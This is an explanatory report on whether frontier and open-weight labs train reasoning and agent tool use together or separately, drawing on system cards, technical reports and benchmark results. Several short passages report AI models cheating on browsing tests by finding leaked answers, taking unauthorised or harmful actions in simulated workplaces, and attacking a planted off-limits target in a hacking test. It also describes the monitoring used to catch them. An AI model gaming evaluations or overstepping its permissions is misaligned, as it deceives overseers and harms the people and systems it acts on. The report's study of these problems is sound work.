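OpenAI also reports that it used about ten times more compute for RL and that performance kept improving. It does not say how that compute was split between text problems and tool tasks, so tool tasks could have taken a small part of the increase or most of it.

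The training section of OpenAI's system card for o3 describes models learning through RL to think at length, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. It does not mention tools, although the launch announcement shows that o3's training included them. The absence of tools from a system card's description of RL for reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model was trained without them.

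A missing product feature is also poor evidence of how a model was trained. At launch, o3 could use ChatGPT's built-in search and Python tools while reasoning. Outside developers could connect o3 to their own functions, but OpenAI told them that support for the built-in tools during reasoning would come later. ChatGPT users and developers had the same trained model with different software around it.

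### What scores with and without Python measure

With a Python interpreter, o4-mini solved 99.5% of the 2025 AIME with one attempt per problem, and o3 solved 98.4%. OpenAI says the interpreter improved both models' results. It also warns against comparing these scores with those of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam considerably easier.

Testing one model with and without Python removes some of the uncertainty, because the weights stay the same. But it measures how much the tool helps a finished model, not how much the training helped.

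| Comparison | What differs | What the gap in scores measures |
|---|---|---|
| One model, tested with and without Python | Access to the tool | How much the tool helps that model |
| A text-trained and a tool-trained model, both tested with Python | Training | How much the training improves tool use |
| A text-trained and a tool-trained model, both tested without Python | Training | How far practice with tools helps or harms reasoning in text |
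| A text-trained model without Python and a tool-trained model with it | Both | The combined effect |

Comparing o3's scores with and without Python shows only how much o3 gains from having the tool during the test. Both scores come from a model trained with tools, so the score without Python doesn't show how a model trained purely in text would perform. A model without tool training might also gain from an interpreter, since some models can use one when prompted. ReTool's main result compares a model trained and tested with an interpreter to one trained and tested without it, so it combines the benefit of the training with the benefit of having the tool during the test.

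To isolate the effect of training with tools, OpenAI would need to train a second version of o3 with the same amount of RL but no tool tasks, then test both versions with Python. The announcement includes no such model. The 2025 AIME would also be a bad test for this now, because o4-mini with Python got only about one answer in 200 wrong, which leaves almost no room for a model with better tool training to score higher.

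A model with web access may also find a test's answers online, so without checks, a rise in score could come from better searching for answer keys. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini with browsing on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked websites where it had seen models cheat. It also had another model read every attempt, and counted an attempt as wrong if the model being tested appeared to have found a page giving away the answer. OpenAI also found leaked answers to GAIA, another test it used for deep research, and blocked several sites.

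### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched deep research, it said it planned to combine the product with Operator, its agent for taking actions on websites. ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025 and joined browsing, text research and code in one environment. On 17 July, OpenAI added a note to the deep research announcement, telling users that the new product gave deep research access to a visual browser. The note describes what users could now do, but the model behind the product could have been trained on all these activities together or in separate stages.

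OpenAI's standard account of training has changed little since o3. Its system cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra all use almost the same opening passage on learning to reason through RL as the o3 card. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September 2026, also leaves out tools. As with o3, this omission is little evidence that the model was trained without them.

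In the card's section on alignment, OpenAI writes that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they arise. It also trained Astra to take care over actions with serious consequences, such as making purchases, and to follow a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. A company can penalise an unauthorised action only in a training episode that lets the model act, so the penalties are good evidence that Astra trained in environments as well as on text problems.

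OpenAI tested that caution in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software, where ambiguous instructions made mistakes likely. It ran the tests with and without the written policy in the model's input.

| Rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

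Reading the policy cut the earlier model's rate by more than half. It made little difference to Astra, which was already much more cautious without it. This would be expected if training had taught Astra to be cautious, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the test cannot separate the effects of those differences.

In the card, OpenAI also says it built no training environments specifically to prepare Astra for one of the tests. In that test, the company gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI says the result shows whether penalties on other tasks carried over. It does not say in that discussion what the other tasks were, so outsiders cannot judge how much they differed from the test.

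OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a standard form completed under the EU's AI Act. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it generated by earlier OpenAI models. Specialised models may also have produced examples for reasoning and coding, and experienced professionals created data that represents real knowledge work. The form mainly covers where content came from and whether the company respected copyright. OpenAI's answers do not list RL tasks, describe training stages or give shares of compute.

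The form also lets companies leave dynamic datasets out of their size estimates. A company might reasonably treat RL trajectories as dynamic and omit them, because the model produces new ones throughout the run. The total of 10 trillion tokens therefore doesn't show how much agent training Astra received. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for its largest training run so far, but that figure covers the whole run, so it doesn't show the amount of agent training either.

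### Anthropic's Claude models

Anthropic introduced extended thinking with tool use in its Claude 4 series. In extended thinking, Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and with tool use it can call tools during that reasoning. Combined with interleaved thinking, this outwardly resembles ReTool's loop.

A developer using Claude can see it reason between tool calls but can't tell how much of that behaviour came from examples and how much from RL. DeepSeek's V3.2 occasionally reasoned between tool calls even before RL reinforced the behaviour.

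By 2026, Anthropic was using one model for both reasoning and agent work. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes them as two configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic reports that the shared model is better at coding and knowledge work, which often involve tools, and at new mathematical and scientific reasoning.

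The setting for how much effort a model puts into a task also applies to agent work. In June, a correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 changed the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a long-running simulation of a vending-machine business, from "max" to "high". Raising effort from "high" to "max" did not improve the result, which is useful to know when using the model but does not show what it practised during training.

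### Google's Gemini models

Google's documents often use the phrase "multi-step", which does not necessarily involve tools, since a model can write a mathematical proof with many steps without calling one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from August 2025, describes new RL techniques that could use multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. It lists "tool-use data" separately, with other post-training material such as instructions and human preferences. The tool-use data may have been examples for the model to imitate, so its inclusion does not show that Deep Think learned to use tools through RL.

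Google has been more direct about the Gemini 2.5 family as a whole, saying that the models learned from RL environments that required multi-step actions and tool use. This describes agent RL, but the statement doesn't list the environments or how often the models trained in them.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) repeats the sentence about multi-step reasoning and theorem proving almost word for word. It mentions tool use only among the abilities that Google tested. Theorem proving would count as training with a tool only if the model used a proof checker while still working on the proof. The checker might instead have marked only the finished proof, as DeepSeek's tests marked finished programs. In July 2026, Google (2026) still listed its post-training data for the EU under the broad headings of instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and human preferences.

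Google's product range has become more unified. The index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model for operating software. With Gemini 3 Pro, Deep Think became an optional mode of the main model, and as of November 2026 the index listed no newer model dedicated to computer use. Google could have combined these skills by training one model on all of them together or by adding them in sequence.

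Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes model training in about one page, under safety and security mitigations. Most of the report's more than 90 pages cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards and loss of control. Such a report is meant to justify a release, so it is unlikely to include a full training recipe.

### What outsiders cannot conclude

OpenAI's account of o3 omits the mixture of training tasks, the share of compute each kind received, and whether reasoning and agent tasks were used in the same training stage. The model cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think omit the same details.

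One laboratory could spend 95% of its RL compute on maths and programming problems in text, then add a short final stage of web browsing. Another could mix browsing and maths equally in every batch from the first day. Agent training would be a small addition to reasoning training in the first laboratory and part of the same process in the second, but both could truthfully announce, as OpenAI did, that they had trained a reasoning model to use tools through RL.

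Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how tool training affected o3's reasoning, because the model was also trained with about ten times more RL compute than its predecessor, and either change could have made it better at maths. The published documents also don't show whether agent tasks took up a larger share of training for GPT-6 Astra than for o3. Astra does far more agent work, but a company can change its product and its training mixture at different speeds.

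Users of OpenAI's deep research could not read the model's own reasoning, which might have offered some clues about its training. OpenAI had a version of o3-mini summarise the chain of thought. The summaries could leave out patterns that might point to particular training tasks, such as how often the model considered a search but did not run it.

The missing details also make it hard to check whether a closed model is "only" a reasoning model. The training section of o3's system card, for example, could have led a reader to conclude wrongly that o3 was only a reasoning model.

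## Do published training pipelines combine reasoning and agent training or keep them apart?

Developers that publish their models' weights usually describe the stages of training too, and they differ on whether to combine reasoning and agent training. DeepSeek combined them in one RL stage for V3.2, then dropped that stage for V4. Zhipu AI ran them one after the other for GLM-5. Other developers trained separate copies of a model for different skills and merged them afterwards. All these approaches produce a single model with both skills.

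*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) comes from the Chinese company StepFun, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) comes from the Korean company Upstage. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a model for scientific work.

In these reports, an *expert*, or specialist, is a copy of the model that developers train on one kind of task. *On-policy distillation* passes an expert's skill to another model. The student model writes its own attempts, and the expert, acting as teacher, supplies the probability it would have given each token.

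| Model | Date | Stages after pre-training | Where reasoning with tools sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Separate specialists; supervised training on their outputs; one mixed RL stage | Among the agent tasks |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Supervised training; reasoning RL; agentic RL; general RL; on-policy distillation | In the reasoning stage |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 2026 | Supervised training; separate experts; supervised training on their outputs; further RL | Tool use has its own expert |
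| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | Separate specialists; on-policy distillation | Not specified |
| Solar Open 2 | July 2026 | Supervised training; RL mainly on science and maths; twelve specialists; on-policy distillation | Tool use belongs to the agent family of specialists |
| Intern-S2-Preview | 2026 | Supervised training; one reasoning expert and one agentic expert; on-policy distillation | With the agentic expert |

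### One mixed stage: DeepSeek-V3.2

V3.2 is the clearest case of combined training, but even there DeepSeek first trained separate specialists from the same base model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists six domains: mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. DeepSeek trained each specialist with large-scale RL, then used it to generate training examples in its domain. Finally, it trained one new model on all of these examples, and that model performed only slightly worse than the specialists.

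In the mixed stage that followed, DeepSeek ran GRPO for thousands of steps on reasoning problems, agent tasks and general requests together, which it says closed the remaining gap with the specialists. It mixed them to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new skill damages an older one. If a model is trained on maths and then only on web search, nothing in the search stage rewards it for staying good at maths. Keeping maths problems in the mix means that any decline lowers the model's rewards straight away, so training can correct it.

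The agent tasks came in four types.

| Type of agent task | Number of tasks | What the model does | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent | 50,275 | Finds facts about obscure subjects on the web | Real |
| Code agent | 24,667 | Fixes a reported problem in a software project | Real |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Solves maths, logic and data-science problems by running code | Real |
| General agent | 4,417 | Completes tasks such as planning a trip under many constraints | Synthetic |

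These add up to 85,267 tasks, 59% of them for search and 7% for the code interpreter. The counts exclude text-only reasoning problems, so they do not show how much of the mixed stage went to agent training.

DeepSeek put much of its effort into giving agent tasks the kind of automatic check that maths problems already had. For search, one agent explored an obscure subject and wrote a question with an answer. Other agents tried the question, and a checking agent kept it only if the original answer was right and all the other agents' answers were wrong. For coding, DeepSeek collected reported problems from GitHub along with the changes that had fixed them. It accepted an environment built from these only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no test that had passed before.

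For general tasks, an agent built 1,827 synthetic environments, each with its own tools and a program to check solutions. In one task, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, and the budget for meals on the second day depends on the price of that night's hotel. Such a plan is hard to find but easy for a program to check. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts.

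This work allowed reasoning and agent tasks to share one reward design. DeepSeek scored both with a rule-based check of the outcome, a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language. For general requests, a model graded each response against a rubric written for that prompt. DeepSeek also used rubrics for some search tasks, because it wanted answers to be helpful as well as correct. The reward system therefore mainly separated tasks with a checkable result, including maths and most agent tasks, from tasks without one.

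In V3.2's code-interpreter tasks, the model works much as ReTool's did on competition maths. ReTool presented this as reasoning, whereas DeepSeek counted it as agent work. The label made little difference for V3.2 because reasoning and agent tasks went into the same stage. In a pipeline with separate stages, the label determines when the model practises a task and which other tasks it practises alongside it.

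DeepSeek found that domains needed different penalties for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The penalty helped in some domains, but for mathematics a weak penalty, or none, could work better. A single training stage can handle this by setting the penalty for each task.

### Successive stages: GLM-5

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained GLM-5 with supervised learning on conversation, reasoning, coding and agent tasks. They then used reinforcement learning in three stages, first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, and finally on general qualities such as factual accuracy, empathy and writing style.

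The reasoning stage in *GLM-5* covers maths, science, code and tool-integrated reasoning in roughly equal shares. For the tool-based part, the developers reused the harder maths and science problems and worked with outside annotators on new questions designed to require external tools. They scored each attempt as right or wrong. The report describes steady gains in all four domains, so mixing problems with and without tools caused no obvious trouble at this stage.

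The agentic stage covered more than 10,000 software engineering environments, command-line tasks and searches that require several linked facts. This work differs from solving a maths problem with a Python tool mainly in scale. An agent fixing a large program may make hundreds of tool calls and work for hours, while ToRL's model made one or two calls per problem.

Long episodes are also the practical reason for giving agentic RL its own training system. Suppose 31 of 32 attempts finish within ten minutes and the last takes two hours. If the system waits for all 32 before updating the model, most of its chips sit idle for 110 minutes. Zhipu AI therefore used separate systems to produce attempts and to update the model, so that neither had to wait for the other. But the model may then change several times during a long attempt, so the training program has to limit the effect of tokens whose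 probability has since changed too much.

Text-only reasoning can run into the same problem. When Intern-S2-Preview was being trained, a few very long reasoning attempts held up whole batches, so the training system pauses unfinished attempts, updates the model and then resumes them. The need for special infrastructure thus depends on how much episodes vary in length, and tool use is only one cause of that variation.

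According to *GLM-5*, optimising for one goal after another can steadily weaken skills the model learned earlier. DeepSeek had mixed the tasks to prevent this forgetting. Zhipu AI trained in stages, allowed some forgetting, and then repaired it with a final round of on-policy distillation, using the saved models from the ends of earlier stages as teachers. On maths prompts, for example, the reasoning-stage model could supply the token probabilities.

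### Separate experts, merged afterwards

#### Step 3.5 Flash: experts as sources of examples

StepFun's pipeline has almost the same structure as V3.2's. After shared supervised training, StepFun used RL to train expert models in maths, code, science, tool use, long documents, human preference and agentic reasoning. These models then generated solutions, and StepFun removed those with faults such as mixed languages or excessive reasoning. It trained a single student model on the remaining solutions, then trained that model further with RL.

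*Step 3.5 Flash* explains why StepFun trains separate experts and then combines their skills in one model. A single model trained directly on everything often ends up weaker in particular domains. Separate experts avoid this, but keeping them separate would mean maintaining and improving many models at once. StepFun considers training one model on the experts' filtered solutions more stable and efficient than combining the skills directly through RL. This training also leaves less for the later RL stage to do.

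Even in RL, StepFun used different settings for reasoning and tool use. In each round, it sampled 256 prompts with 16 attempts each for reasoning (4,096 attempts) and 128 prompts with 8 attempts each for tool use (1,024 attempts). But its setting for human preference, 512 prompts with 8 attempts each, also differed from the one for reasoning, so different batch settings are weak evidence that reasoning and agent training are distinct in kind.

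#### DeepSeek-V4: the mixed stage disappears

For V4, as for V3.2, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each had supervised training followed by GRPO. DeepSeek then produced the final model through on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers, which replaced V3.2's mixed RL stage.

*DeepSeek-V4* says this approach largely avoids the loss of performance that developers often see with mixed RL or weight merging. In weight merging, developers combine experts by doing arithmetic on their weights, such as averaging the corresponding numbers in two copies. The developers of K2-Horizon used this method. Merging can take very little compute, but the average of two sets of weights that each work well may work badly.

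Some of the specialists that served as V4's teachers differed in how long they reasoned as well as in the kind of task they had practised. V4 offers three levels of reasoning effort, and DeepSeek trained separate specialists for these levels, with different length penalties and limits on the amount of text.

#### Solar Open 2: twelve specialists

Upstage first gave Solar Open 2 supervised training and a round of RL centred on science and maths. It then trained twelve specialists in three families:

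- **Reasoning:** maths, science and engineering, and code.
- **Agents and tools:** coding, general tool use, work in a single workspace, work across several workspaces, and search.
- **Preference and alignment:** instruction following, human preference, safety, and abstention, which means declining to answer when appropriate.

Upstage split programming between two families, roughly at the point where a model starts working inside an environment. The coding agent edits and runs software inside real projects through programs such as OpenHands and Claude Code, which connect the model to its tools. Upstage trained it with several of these programs because a model trained with only one becomes too dependent on that program's tool formats. The code specialist in the reasoning family presumably handles self-contained programming problems.

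The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* treats building skills and combining them as separate problems. Upstage aimed to let each specialist reach its best performance, then combine the specialists without sacrificing one skill for another. This reasoning supports separating any skills that might compete, and Upstage applied it to safety and abstention as well as to maths and search.

#### Intern-S2-Preview: one reasoning expert and one agentic expert

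Shanghai AI Laboratory trained separate experts from the same supervised model, one on a mixture of reasoning tasks and another on agent tasks. *Intern-S2-Preview* gives the most direct reason for keeping the two apart: they differ so much that training them together can cause "optimization conflicts" and stop the model from making full use of the feedback in each domain.

This kind of conflict arises when an update that helps one task makes another worse. Agent training might make a model more likely to call a search engine when it is uncertain, while maths training might make it more likely to keep working through the problem. If both depend on the same weights, each update can partly undo the other. The developers also considered using many narrower experts as teachers, but their preliminary tests suggested that the extra teachers would require a lot of resources and add little.

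The agentic expert trained on general tasks that the laboratory generated and on coding and terminal tasks from seven public collections totaling about 215,000 tasks. As in GRPO, the score for the finished session determined the credit for everything the model wrote in it. But if a session did better than average and contained an invalid or repeated tool call, the training program could multiply the credit for that call by a weight, reducing it or turning it into a penalty. For example, if the session's advantage was +0.75, a weight of 0 would give the bad call no credit, and a weight of −1 would give it −0.75. Sessions with negative advantages kept their original scores.

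This adjustment suits tool calls because software can often detect a malformed call with certainty, while a poor step in written reasoning is harder to spot. It changes only how the program distributes credit within an episode, and the underlying method is still RL with a score at the end.

### How on-policy distillation works

The four pipelines that use on-policy distillation all rely on the same basic procedure.

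1. The training system picks a prompt and a suitable teacher, such as the maths expert for a maths problem.
2. The student writes a complete attempt, including any tool calls.
3. The teacher reads the attempt and calculates the probability it would have given each token at that point. It does not write an attempt of its own.
4. The training program makes the student's probabilities more like the teacher's.

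The measure of how far apart they are is the *reverse KL divergence*. Call the student's probability for a possible next token *v* π_S(*v*) and the teacher's π_T(*v*). At one position in the text, the divergence is

*D* = Σ π_S(*v*) × ln(π_S(*v*) / π_T(*v*)),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree completely. DeepSeek's objective for V4 adds up this quantity for all the teachers, with a weight for each.

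GLM-5 and Intern-S2-Preview use a cheaper version that considers only the token the student actually wrote. If that token is *y*, its advantage is

*A* = ln π_T(*y*) − ln π_S(*y*).

The advantage is positive if the teacher assigned the token a higher probability than the student did, and negative if it assigned a lower one. It replaces GRPO's advantage.

#### Example: whether to call a tool

Suppose a student model is partway through a research question, and its next token could open a tool call, continue the reasoning in text, or begin the final answer. The teacher, an agentic expert, strongly favours a search.

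| What the next token does | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a tool call | 0.20 | 0.80 | ln(0.80/0.20) = +1.39 |
| Continues in text | 0.70 | 0.15 | ln(0.15/0.70) = −1.54 |
| Begins the answer | 0.10 | 0.05 | ln(0.05/0.10) = −0.69 |

If the student opens a tool call, the update makes that choice more likely next time. If it continues in text, the update makes that less likely. The full divergence weights all three cases by the student's own probabilities:

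*D* = (0.20 × −1.39) + (0.70 × 1.54) + (0.10 × 0.69) ≈ 0.87.

Suppose the teacher were instead a maths expert that had learned to work in text and gave the tool call a probability of 0.05. The advantage for opening a tool call would be ln(0.05/0.20) = −1.39, the negative of the agentic expert's. If both teachers scored the same attempt with equal weight, their effects on that token would cancel.

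Solar Open 2 and Intern-S2-Preview avoid this by assigning each prompt to one teacher, so the student can learn to search on research questions and to keep reasoning on maths problems. This does not remove every conflict, since one set of weights still has to support both habits. But the student no longer has to learn to balance them by trial and error, because each teacher demonstrates the right behaviour in its own domain.

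#### One token or the whole vocabulary

The version that takes less compute gives a noisy signal. In the example, a single attempt produces an advantage of +1.39, −1.54 or −0.69, depending on which token the student writes. The average settles at −0.87 only over many attempts. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this noise often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Upstage does the same for Solar Open 2.

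With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the complete comparison requires 25.6 billion teacher probabilities for an attempt of 256,000 tokens, while the version that uses one probability per token requires 256,000. DeepSeek avoids storing them all by saving a compact internal result from the teacher at each position and reconstructing the probabilities when it needs them. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so each chip needs to hold only one teacher's final layer at a time.

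Shanghai AI Laboratory found the version that needs less computation stable enough, probably because its student and teachers were already similar. Both teachers came from the same supervised model, and the student had a short round of supervised training on their attempts before distillation began. A teacher's probabilities carry little useful information when the student's attempts are too unlike anything the teacher would have written.

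#### Comparison with examples and with rewards

V3.2 and Step 3.5 Flash instead trained the student to imitate attempts that their experts had written. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* objects that a student trained this way gets no guidance about the situations its own mistakes lead to. An expert in software repair may rarely edit the wrong file, so its examples seldom show the student how to recover from that error. In on-policy distillation, the student makes the mistake during training, and the teacher scores what the student writes next.

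The objection is a serious one for long agent tasks, where one bad action can change everything that follows. But DeepSeek's results with V3.2 suggest that the loss in performance can be small, since its imitation-trained model performed nearly as well as the specialists even before the mixed RL stage. That stage then trained the model on its own attempts, which made up for part of what imitation leaves out.

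On-policy distillation also gives more detailed feedback than a reward for the final answer. A teacher scores each token separately, whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Distillation doesn't need to compare several attempts at the same question either, so GLM-5's developers cut attempts per prompt from 32 in reasoning RL to one in distillation and could use many more prompts in each update.

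Upstage did not reward correct answers during distillation. It argued that the specialists' probabilities already reflected such rewards from their own training, and that without rewards, the student had nothing to exploit. This makes the student unlikely to outperform its teachers. Upstage accepted that because it wanted one model that matched twelve strong specialists, and did not expect the merging stage to improve on them.

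Distillation treats reasoning and agent attempts the same way. In Intern-S2-Preview, the distillation objective is the reasoning RL objective with only the advantage changed, and tool results are still masked from the loss. Once the expert teachers are trained, a maths attempt and a web-search attempt differ mainly in which teacher scores them and which tokens are masked.

### What the change from V3.2 to V4 shows

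DeepSeek had a working pipeline that trained reasoning and agent skills together, but replaced it with one that trained them separately. The two kinds of training may really be different, and developers may have discovered this when they tried to combine them. Or it may be hard to engineer a single RL run that trains many skills, whatever the skills are.

Intern-S2-Preview offers the best support for a real distinction between reasoning and agent training. Its developers separated the two because they expected conflicts between them, and saw little benefit in splitting training further. It would be a coincidence that this split captured most of the gain if any other would have done equally well. However, the preliminary tests they describe compared a few broad experts with many narrow ones. To show that the line between reasoning and agents was the important one, they would also have needed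 to compare their two experts with a single model trained on everything, and with two experts divided in some other way.

The change at DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it first appears. V3.2 already had separate specialists for mathematics and agentic search. For V4, DeepSeek changed how it combined the specialists, replacing imitation and mixed RL with on-policy distillation. Its explanation of that decision includes no scores for a version of V4 trained the old way.

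The two models' results cannot fill that gap. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a command-line terminal, V3.2 scored 46.4% and the larger version of V4 scored 67.9%. But that version has 1.6 trillion parameters, compared with V3.2's 671 billion, and it has a new architecture and new pre-training. DeepSeek also tested the two models with different agent software. Any of these differences could account for much of the improvement.

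Developers have also divided training in different places, which suggests there is no single natural boundary. DeepSeek separated maths from coding and used separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort. Upstage separated safety from abstention. Using separate teachers for two skills doesn't by itself show that they require fundamentally different kinds of training, whether the skills are long and short reasoning, as at DeepSeek, or reasoning and agent work.

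Conflicts also occur within reasoning training. *Intern-S2-Preview* reports that tasks in its reasoning mixture interfered with one another, partly because the model's answers varied much more on some tasks than on others. The developers kept those tasks together but adjusted the size of the updates. They weakened the credit for successes when answers to a prompt were very similar, so that the model would not settle too early on one approach. They weakened the penalties for failures when answers varied widely, so that the model would keep exploring. This suggests that a conflict between two kinds of task is a matter of degree, and that developers can sometimes manage it without separate experts.

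Developers also classify tool-integrated reasoning differently. DeepSeek listed maths with a code interpreter as an agent task for V3.2, while Zhipu AI placed maths and science problems with tools in GLM-5's reasoning stage. That two experienced teams classified such similar tasks differently suggests there is no clear natural boundary between the two kinds of training. Their choices were probably practical, since a maths problem with a few tool calls is short enough to train alongside text problems, while repairs to large programs benefit from a system designed for very long episodes.

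The engineering explanation therefore accounts for more of the evidence, but it does not rule out a real difference between the skills. Forgetting and conflict are engineering problems, but they also arise from how a model learns, and they could be worse between reasoning and agent tasks than between maths and coding. DeepSeek could also still train reasoning separately, as it did with Speciale, an experimental version of V3.2 trained only on reasoning data.

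DeepSeek trained separate teacher models for maths and agent work, but its released models combine the two skills. The larger version of V4 scored 95.2% on the February 2026 round of HMMT, a student mathematics competition, and resolved 80.6% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, using the same weights for both.

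## Does training in reasoning help or hurt tool use, and the reverse?

If reasoning training and agent training are the same kind of training, practice in either should carry over to the other. A model trained only on maths problems in text should get better at repairing software, and a model trained to use tools should get better at reasoning in general.

Skills within reasoning do not always carry over to one another, so if training in maths fails to improve tool use, that points to a special gap between reasoning and tool use only if the same training helps more with subjects such as programming or science. The method of training matters too, because imitation and RL can have opposite effects on skills the model did not practise.

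The published experiments show partial transfer between reasoning and tool use. Reasoning training appears to help with agent tasks that take a lot of thought, but does little for the basic skill of calling tools correctly. RL on maths problems with a code tool improves answers to science questions, though RL on maths without a tool can too.

### From reasoning to agent tasks

#### Yandex's reasoning stage

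In 2026, the Russian technology company Yandex released a base model with 80 billion parameters. The last of the model's four training stages used 280 billion tokens and was meant to develop reasoning. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026), this stage raised the share of 2026 AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 33.3% to 96.7%.

Yandex also tested whether the stage improved agent skills. It gave the versions of the model from before and after the stage the same supervised training on agent examples, then tested both on agent tasks, with one attempt per task.

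| Benchmark | What the model does | Before the stage | After the stage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Calls functions with the right arguments | 67.8% | 69.2% | +1.4 |
| DeepPlanning, shopping | Plans purchases under constraints | 26.7% | 29.2% | +2.5 |
| τ²-bench | Helps a simulated customer | 69.1% | 73.8% | +4.7 |
| DeepPlanning, travel | Plans trips under constraints | 15.8% | 20.8% | +5.0 |
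| VitaBench | Deals with users and online services | 15.7% | 23.6% | +7.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes problems in real software | 31.0% | 54.2% | +23.2 |

The stage removed about a third of the model's failures on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark (23.2 of 69.0 points), but only about 4% of its failures on BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (1.4 of 32.2 points). BFCL's higher starting score therefore does not explain its smaller gain.

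The scores measure the combined effect of reasoning data and agent data, because Yandex mixed tool-use trajectories with the maths and programming traces at this stage. The agent data included about 7 billion tokens from synthetic database environments and about 1 billion from web searches, along with trajectories from Yandex's own RL runs and from software engineering. The scores therefore don't establish that reasoning practice alone makes a model better at hard agent work while leaving simple tool calling unchanged.

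One result suggests that the reasoning data produced much of the improvement in software repair. In a separate experiment, adding the software-engineering data raised the score on Yandex's software evaluation by 3 points. If the effect was similar in the final run, about 20 of the 23 points came from something else, and the programming traces are an obvious candidate. This estimate is rough because the two experiments may have differed in scale and the effects of different data need not add up.

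Yandex also trained a version on reasoning without tool-use data. After the same supervised agent training, this version did substantially worse on most agent benchmarks than a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Adding agent data greatly narrowed the gap, and the new version matched or beat the Qwen model on some tasks. Yandex then ran RL on versions with and without the agent data, and the version with it trained more stably and reached a higher level.

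These comparisons show that training on reasoning in text did not replace practice with tools, though it may still have helped the model act as an agent. To measure its effect, Yandex would have to compare the version trained on reasoning alone with one trained on neither reasoning nor agent data. The Qwen model cannot serve as that baseline because its developers used different data throughout, possibly including agent data.

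The stage also trained the model to imitate existing traces by predicting the next token, without rewards, so its results are only indirect evidence about reasoning RL.

#### Maths RL without tools

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared imitation and RL directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems. One learned by imitating a larger model's correct solutions, and the other learned through GRPO with a reward for the right answer.

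RL improved the model's scores on science, programming and planning questions, while training it to imitate long reasoning traces damaged several skills that the maths data did not cover. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the base model scored 69.2%, the RL version 70.0% and the imitation version 42.3%.

To summarise such results, Huan and colleagues devised a transferability index. It divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain on maths tests. An index of 100 means the model improved as much elsewhere as on maths, and a negative index means it got worse elsewhere. The RL version scored 79.6 on other kinds of reasoning.

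That figure depends heavily on one test, ACPBench, which asks questions about planning. The base model scored 10.7% on it and the RL version 65.4%, a fivefold relative gain. Without ACPBench, the published scores give an index of about 15.

The low starting score may also reflect the test set-up more than planning ability. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the same base model at 54.3% on ACPBench. They trained it with GRPO for 200 steps on maths problems from the earlier study and added a test of tool use.

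| Test | Base model, Huan and colleagues | After maths RL | Base model, Cheng and colleagues | After maths RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 55.7% | 14.3% | 33.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 42.4% | 47.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| ACPBench (planning questions) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 54.3% | 66.1% |
| ToolUse | not tested | not tested | 30.9% | 22.7% |

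In both studies, maths RL carried over to science and programming questions, but in the second it lowered the tool-use score by 8 points. Adding programming problems to the RL data did not help, and that version scored 20.6% on ToolUse.

When Cheng and colleagues gave the same maths training to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already learned to follow instructions, its ToolUse score rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Its scores fell slightly on two sets of problems solved in text, GPQA-Diamond (from 38.1% to 35.9%) and competitive programming (from 24.4% to 21.0%). Gemma's gain in tool use counts against the idea, suggested by the results above, that tool use is a separate kind of skill.

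Part of Qwen's loss may come from ToolUse's limit of 4,096 tokens per response, since a model that has learned to think for longer may reach the limit before it makes its tool call. The limit is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because Qwen's score on a science test with the same limit rose from 42.2% to 46.4%.

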